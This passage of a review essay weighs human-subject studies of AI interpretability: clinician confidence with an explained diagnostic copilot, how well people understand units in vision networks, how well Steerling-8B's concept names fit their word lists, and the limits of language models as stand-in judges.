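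Explanations can also make doctors more confident without making them more accurate. In *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot* (2026), 16 clinicians in nephrology and obstetrics rated their trust in the system at 5.18 out of 7. They became significantly more confident in their decisions, but their diagnoses didn't significantly improve. With so few clinicians, a modest improvement could have gone undetected. If there was none, the extra confidence is worrying, because a confident doctor has less reason to seek a second opinion.

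### Do larger networks have units that people understand better?

People who audit a network, unlike those who only use its predictions, need to know what its parts do. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested how well people understand single units in nine image networks, none of which was designed to be interpretable. The networks had between 6.8 million (GoogLeNet) and 89 million parameters, and their training sets had between about one million and 400 million images.

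Participants saw reference images that activate a unit very strongly or very weakly, then picked which of two new images activates it more. Random guessing would be correct 50% of the time. The researchers collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units, and 76,000 of those responses passed their quality checks.

People were right about 80% of the time for all nine networks when the reference images were real photographs. Larger networks and more training data did not make the units easier to understand, and the newest architectures did slightly worse than GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old.

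The 80% figure also overstates how interpretable the networks are, because the two images people chose between were the most extreme in the whole dataset. When the researchers tested two networks with slightly less extreme images, from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations, performance fell sharply. With computer-generated reference images, it fell almost to the level of guessing. People had learned to recognise what a unit does at its strongest, which is only a small part of its behaviour. The same doubt applies to any description of a neuron based on the examples that activate it most.

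These results support designing networks to be interpretable instead of waiting for scale to make them so, as Zimmermann and colleagues conclude. But they didn't test a network designed that way. They also found that units active only in a small part of the image or on few occasions were no easier for people to understand. That is discouraging for sparse networks, though training a whole network to be sparse could still have a different effect. Cammarata's retrained InceptionV1 (another name for GoogLeNet) would be a good candidate for the same test, since the claim that nearly all of its last-layer neurons are readable conflicts with the modest results here.

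### The names in Steerling-8B's library

A language model wrote the names for Steerling-8B's concepts, and it could have given a fluent name to a cluster of text that means nothing to people. Madsen and colleagues ran a two-phase study to rule this out.

They first made a word list for each concept, ranking words by

lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w)

where P(w | c) is how often word w appears in passages tagged with concept c, and P(w) is how often it appears overall. If "landlord" made up 1 in 200 words in passages about tenancy law and 1 in 20,000 elsewhere, for instance, its lift would be about 100.

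In the first phase, nine people looked at the word lists for 100 concepts, without the names. For each list they rated, they wrote a name and scored from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. The average of the 303 ratings was 3.52. Of these, 55% were 4 or 5, 27% were 3, and 17% were 1 or 2, which meant that the words were incoherent or noisy. Agreement was moderate, and for 53% of the concepts, everyone who rated the list agreed on whether it was coherent.

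These percentages don't apply directly to the whole library of 33,732 labels. The sample took ten concepts from each of the nine largest subject areas and ten from the rest, even though science alone accounts for 38% of the library. Some lists may also have looked like noise only because the reader didn't know the field.

In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the same word lists for 34 of the concepts. They didn't know where each name came from and never rated their own. The library's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names that people had written in the first phase averaged 3.50. Decoys, which were the names of similar concepts, averaged 2.72 or 2.08 depending on how the researchers chose them. In a direct comparison, the library's name beat a human one with a probability of 0.62, where 0.5 would be a tie.

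The advantage held up in several statistical analyses and was larger for coherent word lists (about half a point) than for incoherent ones (0.22). This is some evidence that the language model was naming real patterns, since names that only sounded fluent should have had the same advantage on both kinds of list. However, the human writers saw only the word list, while the language model had seen 50 to 100 tags from the concept's cluster. The result therefore shows that the model's names are good, but it doesn't show that a language model is better than people at naming things.

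The study shows that the library's names usually fit lists of words from the tagged text. It provides little evidence about Steerling-8B itself, because the lists come from the labelled corpus and not from the model's activations. A name could fit its list perfectly while the model's variable responds to something else. The participants also never saw the model's output, so they could not predict its behaviour, correct it or notice a mistake. People need good names to do any of these, so Guide Labs was right to check the names first.

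### The results by outcome

| Outcome | Where explanations helped | Where they didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation: predicting what a model or unit will do | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues: two visible coefficients gave the best guesses. Zimmermann and colleagues: about 80% correct on extreme images | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues: eight coefficients gave the worst guesses. Ramaswamy and colleagues: 63–65% with concepts, 60% with examples. Zimmermann and colleagues: no gain from scale |
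| Error detection | Bogani and colleagues: 68% with concepts and 55% with labels alone, on emails the model misjudged | Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues: visible coefficients reduced corrections. Kim and colleagues: people believed 54–63% of wrong bird predictions with built-in explanations |
| Decision quality | Bogani and colleagues: 82–83% with concepts and 73–76% without help. *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*: better classification by clinicians | Bogani and colleagues: no significant overall gain over labels alone. Furby and colleagues: no significant gain. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*: no significant gain |
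| Trust and confidence | Kim and colleagues: people preferred models with explanations. *Augmenting Clinical Decision-Making with an Interactive and Interpretable AI Copilot*: more confident decisions | Bogani and colleagues: no overall change in trust. Furby and colleagues: some misplaced trust |
| Fit of concept names (none of the above) | Madsen and colleagues: 3.98 for the library's names and 3.50 for human ones | Many word lists only partly recognisable |

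A gain on one measure doesn't imply a gain on another. Showing people a model's two coefficients produced the clearest gain in their ability to predict its output, but they made no better use of the model. The clearest gains in decision quality come from comparisons with people who had no help at all, and these comparisons don't separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of the prediction.

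People handled short lists of concepts or coefficients better than long ones in every study that compared the two. They could manage six concepts or two coefficients, but had trouble with 32 concepts or eight coefficients. This is a problem for scaling, because a model that covers more subjects needs a longer list.

### Language models as stand-ins for people

Zimmermann and colleagues estimate that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units with people would cost about $25,000, and Steerling-8B has far more concepts than GoogLeNet has units. This cost gives researchers a strong reason to use language models as judges instead. But it doesn't justify skipping human studies in every case, since one of Kim and colleagues' studies, with 50 participants, cost $70.

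Language models can take the place of human users or judges. In *ConSim* (2025), Poché and others had them act as users who learn from concept explanations and then predict a classifier's answers. The paper cites evidence that conclusions from such tests tend to agree with those of human studies, but says the tests don't replace those studies. Some of its models had 500 concepts, so it gave even the language models a shortened list. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* showed that these artificial users can bypass the explanations, so a good score doesn't prove that the explanations helped.

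*CBX-Bench* (2026) uses a council of models to score a concept bottleneck's explanations alongside the images they explain, and checks the scores against human preferences. That check is worthwhile, but preferences can be a poor guide to whether explanations help people. People in the bird experiments preferred models with explanations but still believed most of the wrong predictions, so a judge that matched human preferences perfectly would make the same misjudgement.

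Ratings by people can be just as uninformative. The volunteers in *Concepts from Representations* (2026) judged whether explanations named visible features, described the image faithfully and had a clear causal link to the prediction, but they saw only correct predictions. Their ratings can't show whether the explanations would help anyone notice an error. An explanation can also describe the image faithfully without reflecting how the model made its prediction.

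Guide Labs relies on a language model to rate whether Steerling-8B's concepts match their names. Madsen and colleagues argue that their human study supports using this judge, because people could answer the same kind of question. But the study compared names with each other and didn't compare the judge's ratings with people's. The judge, Mistral Small 3.1, also wrote names for the clusters, so it may rate its own wording higher than a person would.

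An automatic measure is more credible if it predicts what people do. Zimmermann and colleagues released their participants' responses partly to allow this kind of test. The data record which image each person chose, how confident they were and how long they took, so researchers can check whether a measure identifies the units that people got wrong.
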